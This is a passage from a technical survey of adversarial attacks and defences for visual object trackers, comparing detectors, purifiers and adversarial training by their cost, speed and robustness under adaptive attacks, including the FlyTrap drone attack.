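The bigger uncertainty is whether the detector works on other attacks. Jia, Li and Yuan trained both U-Nets on the same two attacks they used for testing, and the second U-Net learned specifically to imitate those attacks. A CSA or RTAA perturbation might resemble the imitation no more than it resembles the clean reconstruction, in which case the detector would not flag it.

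The detector may be responding to a narrower spread of feature values. In its paper's measurements, the standard deviation of the values in the first layer's feature maps fell from 38.0 for clean frames to 15.4 for attacked ones. Some of that drop may be lost detail, because Ad²Attack shrinks the frame and enlarges it again. If so, ordinary motion blur could look a little like an attack.

### Tracking the same video at low frequencies

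The other defence in the survey, *Detecting Adversarial Attacks Based on Tracking Differences in Frequency Bands* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2025), tracks the target in the full video and again in a version that keeps only low frequencies, which carry the coarse structure. The low-frequency result is the stable reference, and a large difference between the two results indicates an attack. The survey lists LaSOT, OTB and UAV videos as the test data.

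Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe a very similar detector in *An Adversarial Detection Method Based on Tracking Performance Difference of Frequency Bands* (2025). It runs two trackers with the same structure and weights, one on the full video and the other on the low-frequency video, and a third module compares their outputs. The method needs no adversarial training. It reached a detection precision of 97.55% on three attacks, CSA, SPARK and TTP. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to four Siamese trackers, including SiamRPN++.

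Detection precision, unlike the tracking score of the same name, normally means the share of alarms that are real. It doesn't by itself determine how often clean video sets off an alarm. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs and the detector caught every attack, a precision of 97.55% would mean false alarms on 2.5% of the clean inputs. In normal use, with far more clean video than attacked video, most of the same detector's alarms would be false.

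The approach depends on perturbations being mainly in fine detail. Zhou and colleagues argue that they must be, because they are invisible. The earlier resizing experiments support this for CSA but less so for RTAA, which probably also alters the coarser structure used as the reference here. RTAA is not among the three attacks that Zhou and colleagues name.

Attacks on transformer trackers might also be hard to detect this way. In image classifiers, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that convolutional networks are misled by the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation, while the low and middle frequencies are particularly effective against transformers. An attacker can also choose low frequencies deliberately, as *Universal Low-Frequency Noise Black-Box Attack on Visual Object Tracking* does. If the same low-frequency perturbation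 misleads both copies of the tracker, they may agree on the wrong box.

A low-frequency branch has a practical advantage over AdvIT because it supplies a box that the system can use after an alarm. Judging by how well SiamRPN++ tracked clean video after heavy resizing, this fallback box would be worse but usable.

If both copies crop their search regions around the full-frequency tracker's last box, one bad box can put the target outside both regions. Letting each copy crop around its own last box avoids this, but then the low-frequency copy can lose a small or blurred target by itself and raise a false alarm.

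### FlyTrap against consistency checks

The attacks discussed so far change pixels in a video file or camera feed. FlyTrap is a physical attack that uses a printed umbrella to shrink the tracker's box, so that a following drone flies closer. Xie and colleagues tested it in repeated flights against three consumer drones. It drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres in 60% of attempts but never crashed it, while a DJI Neo crashed in 60% of attempts and a HoverAir in 80%. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the checks on tracking state that more advanced models have.

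The attack is a hard test for a detector because its effect builds up gradually. A tracker also smooths its own output by searching near the last box and penalising sudden moves, so even a wrong result tends to be consistent with the previous one.

Xie and colleagues reviewed five defences that check consistency over space and time, all originally built for object detectors or multi-object trackers. Two of them, PhyScout and PhySense, examine visual evidence such as feature points inside the box, or an object's texture and behaviour. Xie and colleagues did not run the attack against these. They tested the other three:

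- PercepGuard feeds the last ten boxes to a small recurrent network that guesses what kind of object moves and changes shape in that way. If the tracker is following a person and the guess is anything but "pedestrian", it raises an alarm.
- VOGUES uses a separate object detector and a network that estimates body pose. It raises an alarm if the detector's box overlaps the tracker's by less than 0.5, or if the pose sequence scores below 0.5 for plausible human movement.
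- VisionGuard ignores the image and forecasts the vehicle's own motion from its recent states. It raises an alarm when the actual motion departs too far from the forecast.

For PercepGuard and VOGUES, they then built a version of the attack that also makes the signals under examination look normal. The alarm rates, averaged over four trackers, were:

| Check | Ordinary tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Original attack | Consistent-looking attack |
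|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | – | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard was useful against the original attack but detected the consistent one only 2.8% of the time. That is below the false-alarm rate of about 5% that Xie and colleagues quote from PercepGuard's original tests in traffic, so in a busier scene the attack might trigger no more alarms than normal footage.

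VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time under the consistent attack, but an ordinary umbrella set it off even more often, although the trackers could mostly follow a person holding one. A drone that responded to every alarm would often stop following people when they opened an umbrella, and making VOGUES less sensitive to prevent this would probably also let many attacks through. The alarm rate for the consistent attack varied by tracker. It was 32.4% with MixFormer, a transformer tracker, and 77.9% with a SiamRPN tracker that had a small AlexNet backbone. Xie and colleagues had to retrain VOGUES's pose-sequence network because the original was not public, so the original might give somewhat different rates.

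Making the attack look consistent did little to weaken it. Xie and colleagues scored the attack by the share of frames in which the box shrank onto the umbrella with high confidence, averaged over a range of thresholds. Across the four trackers, the score was 53.6% without any consistency requirement, 57.3% for the version that evades PercepGuard and 48.0% for the version that evades VOGUES.

VisionGuard did worst. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every threshold setting, and at some settings it raised an alarm during ordinary tracking but not during the attack. The test used only one attacked sequence and one ordinary sequence, each about 13 seconds long, so it is weak evidence of how often VisionGuard would fail. But it does show that changing the threshold cannot help when the attacked flight looks smoother than the normal one.

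Nobody has yet tested the consistent-looking attack on a flying drone that runs one of these detectors. The tests on PercepGuard and VOGUES used recorded video, and the flight tests on consumer drones used an umbrella pattern without the consistency feature.

### Where to set the threshold

A rough calculation shows why a smooth attack is so hard to separate from real motion. Suppose an attack halves the width of the box over five seconds at 20 frames per second. The width then shrinks by about 0.7% per frame. A real target's width is inversely proportional to its distance, so if it moves away at speed $v$ from a distance $D$, the width shrinks per frame by about

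$$\frac{v}{D\times 20}$$

If a person is 10 metres from a hovering drone, walking away at 1.4 metres per second shrinks the box by the same 0.7%, and running away at 5 metres per second shrinks it by 2.5%. A threshold low enough to detect the attack would therefore also flag a walker, and one high enough to avoid flagging a runner would let the attack shrink the box more than three times as fast. Adding up changes over several seconds doesn't help much, because people can keep walking away for that long. The check needs evidence that the umbrella or perturbation doesn't affect, such as a separate measurement of distance.

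Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when the detector checks every frame. The drone system of Jia, Li and Yuan has an average false-positive rate of 4.23%, which at 30 frames per second means more than one false alarm per second. They measured this rate on the clean frames of videos in which half the frames were attacked.

Requiring several alarms before acting reduces false alarms. *PAT* (2021), a detector for adversarial videos, classifies a video as adversarial only if it flags at least three frames. That rule suits short clips, but at a false-positive rate of 4.23%, 100 clean frames would contain three or more false alarms about 80% of the time if errors were independent. Under the same assumptions, requiring three alarms in a row would produce a false alarm only every seven or eight minutes. The two-frame delay would matter little, since even the extended RTAA usually needs dozens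 of frames to make SiamRPN++ lose its target completely.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent from frame to frame. A sprint, a sharp turn or an open umbrella lasts for many frames, and so would the disagreement it causes. Neither Jia, Li and Yuan nor Xie and colleagues report false alarms separately for fast-moving targets, and Xie and colleagues give a separate rate for only one natural disturbance, the ordinary umbrella.

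## What the defences cost in clean accuracy and speed

A detector's cost on ordinary video is its false alarms. The other defences cost accuracy, time or both, and they do so on every frame, because they stay in place whether or not anyone is attacking. For SiamRPN++ with a ResNet-50 backbone on clean OTB100 video, the costs are:

| Defence | Clean precision (%), before → after | Added time per frame | Total with tracker | Frames per second |
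|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 91.4 → 81.8 to 85.1 | none | 16 ms | 62 |
| DISCO | 91.4 → 86.0 | not reported | – | – |
| LRR | 91.4 → 87.8 | 39 ms | 55 ms | 18 |
| DiffPure, 1 step | 91.4 → 87.9 | 146 ms | 162 ms | 6 |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 91.4 → 88.2 | 3,391 ms | 3,407 ms | 0.3 |
| Gradient defence | 91.4 → 72.0 | 215 ms | 231 ms | 4 |
| AADN, template only | 90.5 → 88.4 | 0.3 ms | 9.6 ms | 104 |
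| AADN, search region only | 90.5 → 84.7 | 4.9 ms | 14.3 ms | 70 |
| AADN, both | 90.5 → 85.0 | 5.4 ms | 14.7 ms | 68 |

Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the AADN results on their own computer, and Chen and colleagues measured the rest on theirs.

### Accuracy on clean video

Apart from the gradient defence, PGD fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy the most, by 9.6 points. But the loss depends heavily on the test set and the backbone. The same fine-tuning lowers accuracy by only 0.1 points on UAV123. With LRR, the ResNet-50 tracker loses 3.6 points on OTB100 and 0.2 on UAV123, while the MobileNetV2 tracker loses nothing on OTB100 and 1.2 points on UAV123. LRR reduces accuracy less than DISCO does in all six combinations of backbone and test set. The gap is widest with MobileNetV2 on VOT2019, where DISCO lowers EAO from 0.267 to 0.175 and LRR lowers it to 0.240.

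Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. If a share $q$ of the video is under attack, a defence raises the average score when

$$q\times\text{gain under attack}>(1-q)\times\text{loss on clean video}$$

LRR loses 3.6 points on clean video and gains 54.2 under RTAA, so it raises average accuracy once attacks affect more than 3.6 / (3.6 + 54.2), or 6%, of the video. The threshold is 28% under IoU Attack, where LRR gains 9.4 points, and 35% for PGD fine-tuning under RTAA. Few operators would expect attacks that often, so a defence is usually justified only if an attack would do more harm than an ordinary tracking error, for example by crashing a drone.

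The 72.0 for the gradient defence conflicts with the results of Jia and colleagues (2024), who developed it and report that it slightly improves tracking on clean video. Both groups tested it with SiamRPN++ on VOT2019. EAO rose from 0.287 to 0.294 in Jia and colleagues' experiment and fell from 0.277 to 0.197 in the other. The starting scores are close, so the trackers were probably much the same. The most likely cause of the difference is again the defence's hand-set parameters.

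Jia and colleagues report small gains in EAO in 14 of 15 cases, across five trackers and three VOT test sets. They attribute the gains to the removal of natural noise, such as camera sensor noise. The other VOT measures suggest a different cause. The trackers lost the target less often in all 15 cases, but their average overlap fell in 11 of them, so the boxes were generally no better. This fits a calculation that raises the scores around the previous box, because that box is usually right on clean video.

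### Why cleaning the search region costs AADN so much

Wu and colleagues ran AADN on clean video with the template network alone, the search network alone, and both:

| Crops cleaned | OTB100, success | LaSOT, success | VOT2018, EAO | VOT2018, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.695 | 0.496 | 0.352 | 0.29 |
| Template only | 0.672 | 0.501 | 0.343 | 0.30 |
| Search region only | 0.640 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.51 |
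| Both | 0.644 | 0.455 | 0.248 | 0.51 |

The rise in the robustness score from 0.29 to 0.51 means about 76% more tracking failures. If the score counts failures per hundred frames and failures are equally likely in every frame, the undefended tracker would keep the target throughout 42% of ten-second videos, compared with 22% when the search region is cleaned.

Cleaning both crops works slightly better than cleaning only the search region. Wu and colleagues suspect that cleaned crops no longer look like natural images. If so, cleaning only one crop would make the tracker compare images from two different distributions, which could explain the difference.

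If the mismatch were the main problem, though, cleaning only the template should do about as much harm as cleaning only the search region, and cleaning both should undo most of it. Neither happens. A rough calculation shows how little the mismatch seems to matter. Let $T$ and $S$ be the damage from cleaning the template and the search region, and $M$ the extra cost of cleaning only one of them. If these costs simply add up, the three losses are $T+M$, $S+M$ and $T+S$, so

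$$M=\tfrac12\big[(T+M)+(S+M)-(T+S)\big]$$

On OTB100, this gives $M=\tfrac12(0.023+0.055-0.051)\approx0.014$ and $S\approx0.042$. The mismatch accounts for a loss of 0.009 on LaSOT and 0.006 on VOT2018, compared with 0.055 and 0.101 from damage to the search region. So the mismatch may be real, but it is a small part of the loss. The calculation assumes that a mismatch causes the same loss whichever crop is cleaned.

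A more likely cause is that AADN, like LRR, alters clean images as if they were perturbed, because it is trained only on perturbed crops. It would make this mistake once in the template but in every frame of the search region. Training it on clean crops as well, as was done for MUNet, would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

### The frame budget

A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 ms to process each frame. On Chen and colleagues' computer the tracker takes 16 ms of that, so a defence has about 17 ms. LRR needs 39 ms. Chen and colleagues quote a speed of around 25 frames per second, but that is for LRR alone. With the tracker included, it is

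$$\frac{1000}{16+39}\approx18\ \text{frames per second}$$

A second processor would not bring the total speed back up to 25 frames per second, because LRR can't start on a frame until the tracker's box from the previous frame has fixed the search region. Leaving out the resampling network saves 5 ms per frame, which brings the total speed to 20 frames per second.

Chen and colleagues argue that the added time hardly matters against slow attacks such as RTAA and IoU Attack, because attacked frames arrive at less than 0.1 per second. But their own timings for these attacks, 215 and 1,184 ms per frame, equal 4.7 and 0.8 frames per second. The argument also does not apply to clean video, which arrives at full speed, or to fast attacks such as CSA, which takes only 4 ms per frame.

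DiffPure exceeds the time budget with any number of steps. Its three reported times fit a line of about 80 ms plus 66 ms per step, so its default 100 steps would take about 6.7 seconds per frame.

The gradient defence takes 215 ms per frame, the same as the RTAA attack it mirrors. RTAA used ten steps per frame in these tests, at about 21 ms each. If the defence's steps take as long, even one would exceed the 17 ms available. Xie and colleagues also consider this defence impractical for real-time tracking on drones, because computing gradients is much slower than running the tracker.

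AADN fits comfortably within the time budget, though the timings come from different hardware. Wu and colleagues trained it on an RTX 3090 graphics card and presumably timed it there too, and their undefended tracker took 9.35 ms per frame. Chen and colleagues used an RTX A6000, where the same tracker took 16 ms. The two cards have similar computing power, so the difference probably comes from the software or from what each group included in its timing. On an older RTX 2080 Ti, Jia and colleagues ran the tracker at about 13 ms per frame (75 frames per second). If AADN slowed down in the same proportion as the tracker did on Chen and colleagues' computer, the two together would take about 25 ms, which is still within the budget.

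A drone has much less computing power. *PVT++* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 22 frames per second for SiamRPN++ with a MobileNet backbone on a robotic platform. That is about 45 ms per frame, which exceeds the time budget even without a defence. Chen and colleagues measured 13 ms for their MobileNetV2 version. If LRR slowed down by the same factor, it would take about 135 ms per frame on the robot, and the tracker and LRR together would run at 5 to 6 frames per second.

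### Paying once or paying on every frame

Cleaning the template adds almost no time per frame because SiamRPN++ uses the same template for the whole video. Wu and colleagues measured an average of 0.27 ms per frame, or 135 ms over a 500-frame video. That is far longer than a small network should need for one image, so most of it is probably start-up time or measurement error. A tracker that replaces its template during the video would have to clean each new one.

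Adversarial training also takes time only once, before the tracker is put into use. *AdROD* (2026), which defends object detectors for self-driving cars, reports that adversarial training adds no latency once the detector is in use.

For a widely used tracker, a long adversarial training run can take less computing overall than running LRR on every frame. In the earlier example, ten PGD steps stretch training from one day to eleven. LRR takes 39 ms per frame, so at 30 frames per second it needs 1.17 seconds of computing for every second of video. On the same hardware, it would match the ten extra days of training after processing about 8.5 days of video. A hundred drones would reach that total after flying for about two hours each. This comparison leaves out the time needed to train LRR, but a defender can use one trained copy with several trackers, whereas fine-tuning has to be repeated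 for each.

AADN's training is cheaper than that, since each batch needs two forward passes instead of eleven.

### How lost speed becomes lost accuracy

The clean scores above all come from offline tests, in which a tracker can take any amount of time on each frame. With a live camera, new frames keep arriving while the tracker works. *Predictive Visual Tracking* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested trackers under live conditions on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a processor often used on drones. Whenever a tracker finished a frame, it moved on to the newest one and skipped any that had arrived in the meantime. Accuracy fell well below the offline scores, especially for slow trackers.

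Part of this loss comes from delay, because the target has moved by the time the tracker outputs its box. The rest comes from the skipped frames, because the target can move further from the centre of the search region, or leave it, before the tracker processes another frame.

Suppose a target moves 10 pixels per camera frame within SiamRPN++'s 255-pixel search region. The last column below shows how far the target's raw score must exceed that of a rival at the centre. The values come from the cosine-window formula, with the earlier illustrative weight of 0.4 and grid positions 8 pixels apart.

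| Defence | Camera frames per processed frame | Largest movement | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 pixels | 0.02 |
| LRR | 1 or 2 | 20 pixels | 0.07 |
| DiffPure, 1 step | 4 or 5 | 50 pixels | 0.36 |
| Gradient defence | 6 or 7 | 70 pixels | 0.55 |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 102 or 103 | over 1,000 pixels | target outside the region |

LRR would skip about 40% of frames, but the target would still be near the centre each time. With the gradient defence, the target must outscore other candidates by so much that the tracker could select a fairly weak one instead, even without an attack.

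Chen and colleagues' tests on 100 high-speed videos suggest how much accuracy trackers lose when movements between frames are larger. The undefended ResNet-50 tracker had a precision of 71.2 at 240 frames per second and 59.9 at 30. Motion blur may explain some of that 11-point drop, which is about three times the drop LRR causes on clean OTB100 video. The gradient defence would cut the frame rate by nearly as large a factor, but from 30 frames per second, where the movements are already larger. Its accuracy on live video could therefore be well below its offline score.

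Predicting the target's motion can recover some of the loss. Li and colleagues (2021) used a Kalman filter to move the search region to the target's predicted position, which takes about 2 ms on a cheap processor. The later *PVT++* trains a small network to predict the motion. On one drone test set, its motion-only version raised the live success score of SiamRPN++ with MobileNet from 0.305 to 0.385. But under attack, both predictors could still pick up false motion from past boxes.

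Running the defence on fewer frames also saves time. Chen and colleagues propose choosing which frames to skip based on the target's overlap with the previous frame. They report that LRR can then skip 25% of frames while keeping an overlap of at least 85%. This cuts the average time per frame to 16 + 0.75 × 39, or about 45 ms, and raises the speed from 18 to 22 frames per second. Reaching 30 frames per second would require skipping about 56% of frames.

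When LRR skips a frame, any perturbation in that frame reaches the tracker unchanged. An attack that moves the box only slightly each time keeps the overlap high, so the rule could skip the frames that cause the drift. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the tracker withstands each attack when LRR skips frames.

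## What remains when the attacker knows the defence

Most of the tests so far were non-adaptive, so the attacker ignored the defence. An attacker who knows that a cleaning step $g$ comes before the tracker $f$ can compute the perturbation for the two together. With $L$ as the tracking loss, the two kinds of attacker reach

$$\underbrace{L\big(f(g(x+\delta_0))\big),\quad \delta_0=\arg\max_{\delta}L\big(f(x+\delta)\big)}_{\text{non-adaptive}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f(g(x+\delta))\big)}_{\text{adaptive}}$$

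The adaptive loss is always at least as large as the non-adaptive loss, because an adaptive attacker can also choose $\delta_0$. A non-adaptive test therefore gives an upper limit on how well the defence works, and its true performance can be far lower.

The one-pixel blur described earlier shows how large the gap can get, because it removes almost all of a 2-pixel ripple but leaves 73% of an 8-pixel one. Suppose the target's score is 2.5 higher than its nearest rival's, and each brightness level of perturbation reduces that lead by 0.5 for the 2-pixel ripple and by 0.4 for the 8-pixel one. The attacker can use 10 levels on one of the two ripples.

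| Perturbation | Target's lead, no blur | Target's lead, with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Fine ripple | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Coarse ripple | −1.5 | −0.4 |

Blurring the input lets the tracker recover almost perfectly in a test where the attacker ignores the blur and picks the fine ripple. If the attacker accounts for the blur and picks the coarse ripple instead, the tracker loses the target.

### When the gradient misleads the attacker

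An attacker normally needs a gradient through the defence to find the best perturbation for the tracker. Some defences have no useful gradient, so the attack fails even though damaging perturbations exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of this problem and a way round each.

The first is a step with no usable derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression. In the earlier JPEG example, a pattern of strength 24 comes out as 20, and the output stays at 20 until the input strength passes 30. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker cannot tell from it which way to change the pattern. To get around this, the attacker runs the real JPEG step on the forward pass and treats it on the backward pass as if it changed nothing. The attacker can then keep raising the strength until, just past 30, the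 output jumps to 40, so an input change of about 6 changes the output by 20.

Randomness is the second cause. DiffPure adds fresh noise each time it runs, so a gradient from one run partly reflects that run's noise. The attacker averages over $k$ runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)))\big]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L\big(f(t_i(x))\big)$$

where each $t_i$ is one random version of the defence. With 20 independent runs, the random part of the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 4.5. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten runs per step to break a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network.

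Long chains of computation cause the third problem. If each of 1,000 layers multiplied the gradient by 0.99, only 0.004% of it would reach the pixels. An attacker can replace the chain with a shorter approximation on the backward pass. PixelDefend, an early purifier that moves an image towards more probable ones, had kept accuracy under attack at 46%. Athalye and colleagues used this kind of approximation to reduce it to 9%.

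"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and its attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the papers whose defences were broken had used JPEG compression and cropping with rescaling, which are close to the filters that Chen and colleagues put in front of SiamRPN++. The strongest transformations in that paper had left accuracy above 60%, and the adaptive attack reduced it to 0%.

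An attack that uses an approximate gradient can make a purifier look more robust than it is. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested DISCO, the single-image purifier behind LRR's design, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. DISCO's robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right, fell from 47% when the attacker used the backward-pass approximation to 0% when the attacker used the real gradient.

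Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. For example, a single-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a larger perturbation budget may not help the attacker. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of these signs may still be unsound. A defence may also be unsound even if its paper reports tests against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively.

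### Retraining CSA and DFA through AADN

AADN, the U-Net that cleans crops for SiamRPN++, is one of the few tracking defences with detailed results against adaptive attacks. Wu and colleagues (2024) treated AADN and the tracker as one network and retrained the CSA and DFA attack generators against it. The table gives the share of the lost score that AADN recovers under the original and retrained attacks. The score is success on OTB100 and LaSOT, and EAO on VOT2018.

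| Attack | Crops attacked and cleaned | OTB100 | VOT2018 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | Template | 82% → 73% | 68% → 52% | 93% → 76% |
| CSA | Search region | 61% → 32% | 30% → 12% | 57% → 26% |
| CSA | Both | 63% → 21% | 24% → 13% | 52% → 16% |
| DFA | Template | 64% → 61% | 70% → 61% | 85% → 59% |
| DFA | Search region | 62% → 42% | 35% → 18% | 53% → 28% |
| DFA | Both | 59% → 20% | 22% → 15% | 57% → 20% |

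When CSA perturbs both crops on OTB100, retraining the attack against the defence lowers the defended tracker's success from 0.559 to 0.403. The original attack reduced the undefended tracker's success to 0.324, so about a third of the defence's gain remains.

The template holds up much better. The attacker gets only one crop to perturb there, and every search region is clean.

Before the attack generator was retrained, perturbing both the template and the search region on OTB100 had almost the same effect as perturbing the search region alone. After retraining, perturbing both was clearly worse for the tracker (0.403 against 0.461 under CSA). A retrained generator can coordinate the two perturbations, whereas AADN's search network was trained only with a clean template.

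One VOT2018 result looks worse than having no defence. With AADN cleaning the search region, the robustness score under retrained CSA is 1.573, compared with 1.147 for the original attack on the undefended tracker, so the defended tracker loses the target 37% more often. EAO still rises, from 0.069 to 0.104. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the boxes improve but the tracker loses the target more often.

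The 1.147 may be a misprint, though. In the other attacks on the undefended tracker, an EAO of about 0.07 goes with a robustness score of about 2, and an EAO of about 0.13 with one of about 1.1. CSA reverses this pattern, with a robustness score of 1.147 and an EAO of 0.069 on the search region, and 2.145 and 0.123 on the template, so the two robustness scores look swapped. If they are, AADN reduces the failures under retrained CSA from 2.145 to 1.573, and the earlier non-adaptive failure counts for CSA need the same correction. The recovered share of EAO is only 12% either way.

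Retraining CSA is also a fairly mild adaptive attack, because the generator produces each frame's perturbation in one pass and cannot refine it. In *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) retrained several attacks on AVTrack, a transformer tracker for drones. On DTB70's drone videos, AVTrack's precision fell from a clean 84.3 to 71.2 under CSA, 72.3 under DFA and 19.0 under RTAA. AVTrack is a very different tracker from SiamRPN++, but the gap is large enough to suggest that RTAA would be a much harder test for AADN. Wu and colleagues did not run RTAA against AADN, although this would need no special technique, since AADN is an ordinary network with ordinary gradients.

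### An adaptive attack that got weaker

Wu and colleagues also made IoU Attack adaptive, and the defended tracker did better against it than before:

| Test set | Score | IoU Attack, non-adaptive | IoU Attack, adaptive | Clean video, same defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | success | 0.618 | 0.627 | 0.640 |
| VOT2018 | EAO | 0.265 | 0.334 | 0.245 |
| LaSOT | success | 0.386 | 0.432 | 0.432 |

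The adaptive attack did not measurably lower the defended tracker's score on LaSOT, and on VOT2018 the tracker scored higher under attack than on clean video.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to IoU Attack searching for a new perturbation only on some frames, depending on an overlap score, and otherwise reusing the perturbation from earlier frames. With AADN the overlap stays high, so the attack mostly reuses perturbations that have already failed. Wu and colleagues still describe the result as impressive defence performance.

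A real attacker would change the rule that stops the search, or go back to the non-adaptive perturbations. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting the most damaging one for each input. By that standard, AADN's score under IoU Attack is at most 0.618 on OTB100, and at most 0.245 on VOT2018, where the bound takes into account that the attacker can also leave the input unchanged.

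### Which defences have faced an adaptive attack

AADN's results stand out partly because so few other tracking defences have any:

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AADN | CSA and DFA retrained through it | recovers 20–21% on OTB100 with both crops attacked |
| Robust-SAM with memory weighting | attack recomputed against SAM 2 and the defence | recovers 27% with every frame perturbed, 8% with the first |
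| CMDN | yes | better than the undefended tracker |
| Feature-regularised training | yes | best of the methods compared |
| LRR | none | – |
| Run-time gradient defence | none | – |
| Resizing, JPEG, DISCO and DiffPure in front of a tracker | none | – |

Among the detectors, PercepGuard and VOGUES faced a version of FlyTrap designed to look consistent, and PercepGuard missed nearly all of it.

A later paper from the AADN group, *Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training*, lists poor performance under adaptive attack first among the problems of existing tracker defences.

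Chen and colleagues did not compute any of their attacks through LRR, although nothing in its design seems to hide the gradient. Its networks and interpolation weights are all differentiable. The only discrete step is selecting a category with CLIP. That category depends on the template, so it stays fixed when the attacker perturbs only search regions.

Computing time is not much of an obstacle either. Based on the earlier timings for RTAA and LRR, one step through both takes about 140 ms if the backward pass through LRR takes twice as long as the forward pass. At ten steps per frame, a 500-frame video would take about 12 minutes.

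DISCO's fall to 0% suggests that LRR, which extends the same method, may also be vulnerable. The evidence is indirect, because DISCO was protecting a classifier of very small images and LRR uses five frames. LRR's 86.9% precision under RTAA could fall a long way if the attacker knows the defence, but the size of the drop is unknown.

The gradient defence is more awkward to attack because each of its steps already uses the tracker's gradient, so an attacker who differentiates through the defence needs second derivatives. Jia and colleagues report no attack computed this way in the 2020 or 2024 paper. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) studied image purifiers that also run an optimisation loop on each input. They found that attacks that don't carry gradients properly through the loop can make such a purifier look far more robust than it is.

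Lee and Kim give an example of a defence that made a classifier less robust. SODEF, which also processes each input at test time, had a robust accuracy of 57.8% when they computed its gradients with an indirect numerical method, but 49.3% with full gradients. The same classifier without SODEF had 53.7%.

There may be an easier way to beat the gradient defence, one that needs no second derivatives. In the earlier two-place example, the defence always subtracts the same 5 levels, so knowing about it doesn't help the attacker within a single frame. But if the box from the previous frame is wrong, the defence reinforces it. An attacker could wait until the target is blurred or half hidden, concentrate on making the tracker choose the wrong box in that frame, and let the defence preserve the mistake.

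### Retraining and purification faced different attackers

An attack that computes gradients through an adversarially trained tracker is adaptive, because the defence is in the tracker's weights. A purifier is separate from the tracker, so the same attack code is not an adaptive test of purification if it computes gradients through the tracker alone.

This matters for Chen and colleagues' comparison of LRR with fine-tuned trackers. CSA's generator was fixed, so it did not adapt to the defences. Chen and colleagues do not say whether RTAA and SPARK attacked each fine-tuned tracker using its new weights or the original ones. Both attacks compute perturbations while the tracker runs, so the simplest setup would use whichever weights are loaded.

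The scores also suggest that the perturbations were computed on the PGD-trained tracker's weights. On UAV123, SPARK did more damage to that tracker than to the ordinary one. Perturbations computed on one set of weights usually lose some of their effect on another, particularly when they have to move the box to a chosen place. It would be surprising if perturbations computed on the ordinary tracker did more damage to one trained to resist perturbations.

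If the attacks used the new weights, LRR's 86.9 under RTAA on OTB100 is a non-adaptive score, while PGD training's 50.2 is an adaptive one. Some unknown part of the 37-point gap then comes from the difference in what the attacker knew. If the attacks used the original weights, the comparison is fairer, but both scores overstate robustness.

AADN's results hint at how much of purification's benefit could disappear when the attacker knows the defence. When CSA attacks the search region on OTB100, AADN recovers 66% of the lost precision before retraining and 35% after. Fine-tuning recovered 30% to 35% under RTAA. CSA is a weaker attack than RTAA, so these numbers are not a fair basis for ranking the two defences, but they make it hard to treat purification's large lead as established.

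In image classification, adversarial training was more robust than input purification once attackers took the defence into account. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the 47% robustness that Madry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. PixelDefend, a purification method, had only 9% at the same perturbation budget, and adding it to an adversarially trained classifier did not improve robustness further.

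### Stronger attacks on diffusion purification

Diffusion purifiers for still images have had much more scrutiny than any tracking defence. DiffPure seemed strong at first partly because it is hard to differentiate. Ordinary backpropagation through the denoising steps needs too much memory, so the DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second equation. The accuracy of this gradient depends on the accuracy of the numerical solver.

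Lee and Kim instead let the attacker remove the same amount of noise in fewer steps, which made ordinary backpropagation possible. Their attack lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.4% to 46.8%, and that of GDMP, a similar purifier, from 75.6% to 24.1%.

The choice of attack mattered too. Under AutoAttack, a standard test that combines four attacks, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6%, which was about 17 points higher than under PGD with averaging over random runs.

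*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) counters the vanishing gradient by adding a loss at intermediate steps of the purifier. This loss pushes each partly denoised image away from the matching image in the noising process, so the attacker gets a gradient signal without backpropagating through the whole chain. To save memory, the attack recomputes the chain one segment at a time during backpropagation. It lowered robust accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 and over 10% on ImageNet's larger photographs, compared with earlier attacks.

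*ADBM* (2024) also judges earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure insufficient. Using full gradients and many random samples, it measures a robust accuracy of 41% to 46% for diffusion purification with 100 denoising steps. With one of the two sampling methods, a single step also gave 41%, so the extra steps did not improve robustness.

A later attack, DiffBreak, uses coarse patterns designed to be hard for people to notice. Wesego and Rooshenas report that these patterns make standard diffusion purification collapse. Coarse patterns are a natural choice because moderate added noise obscures fine detail first.

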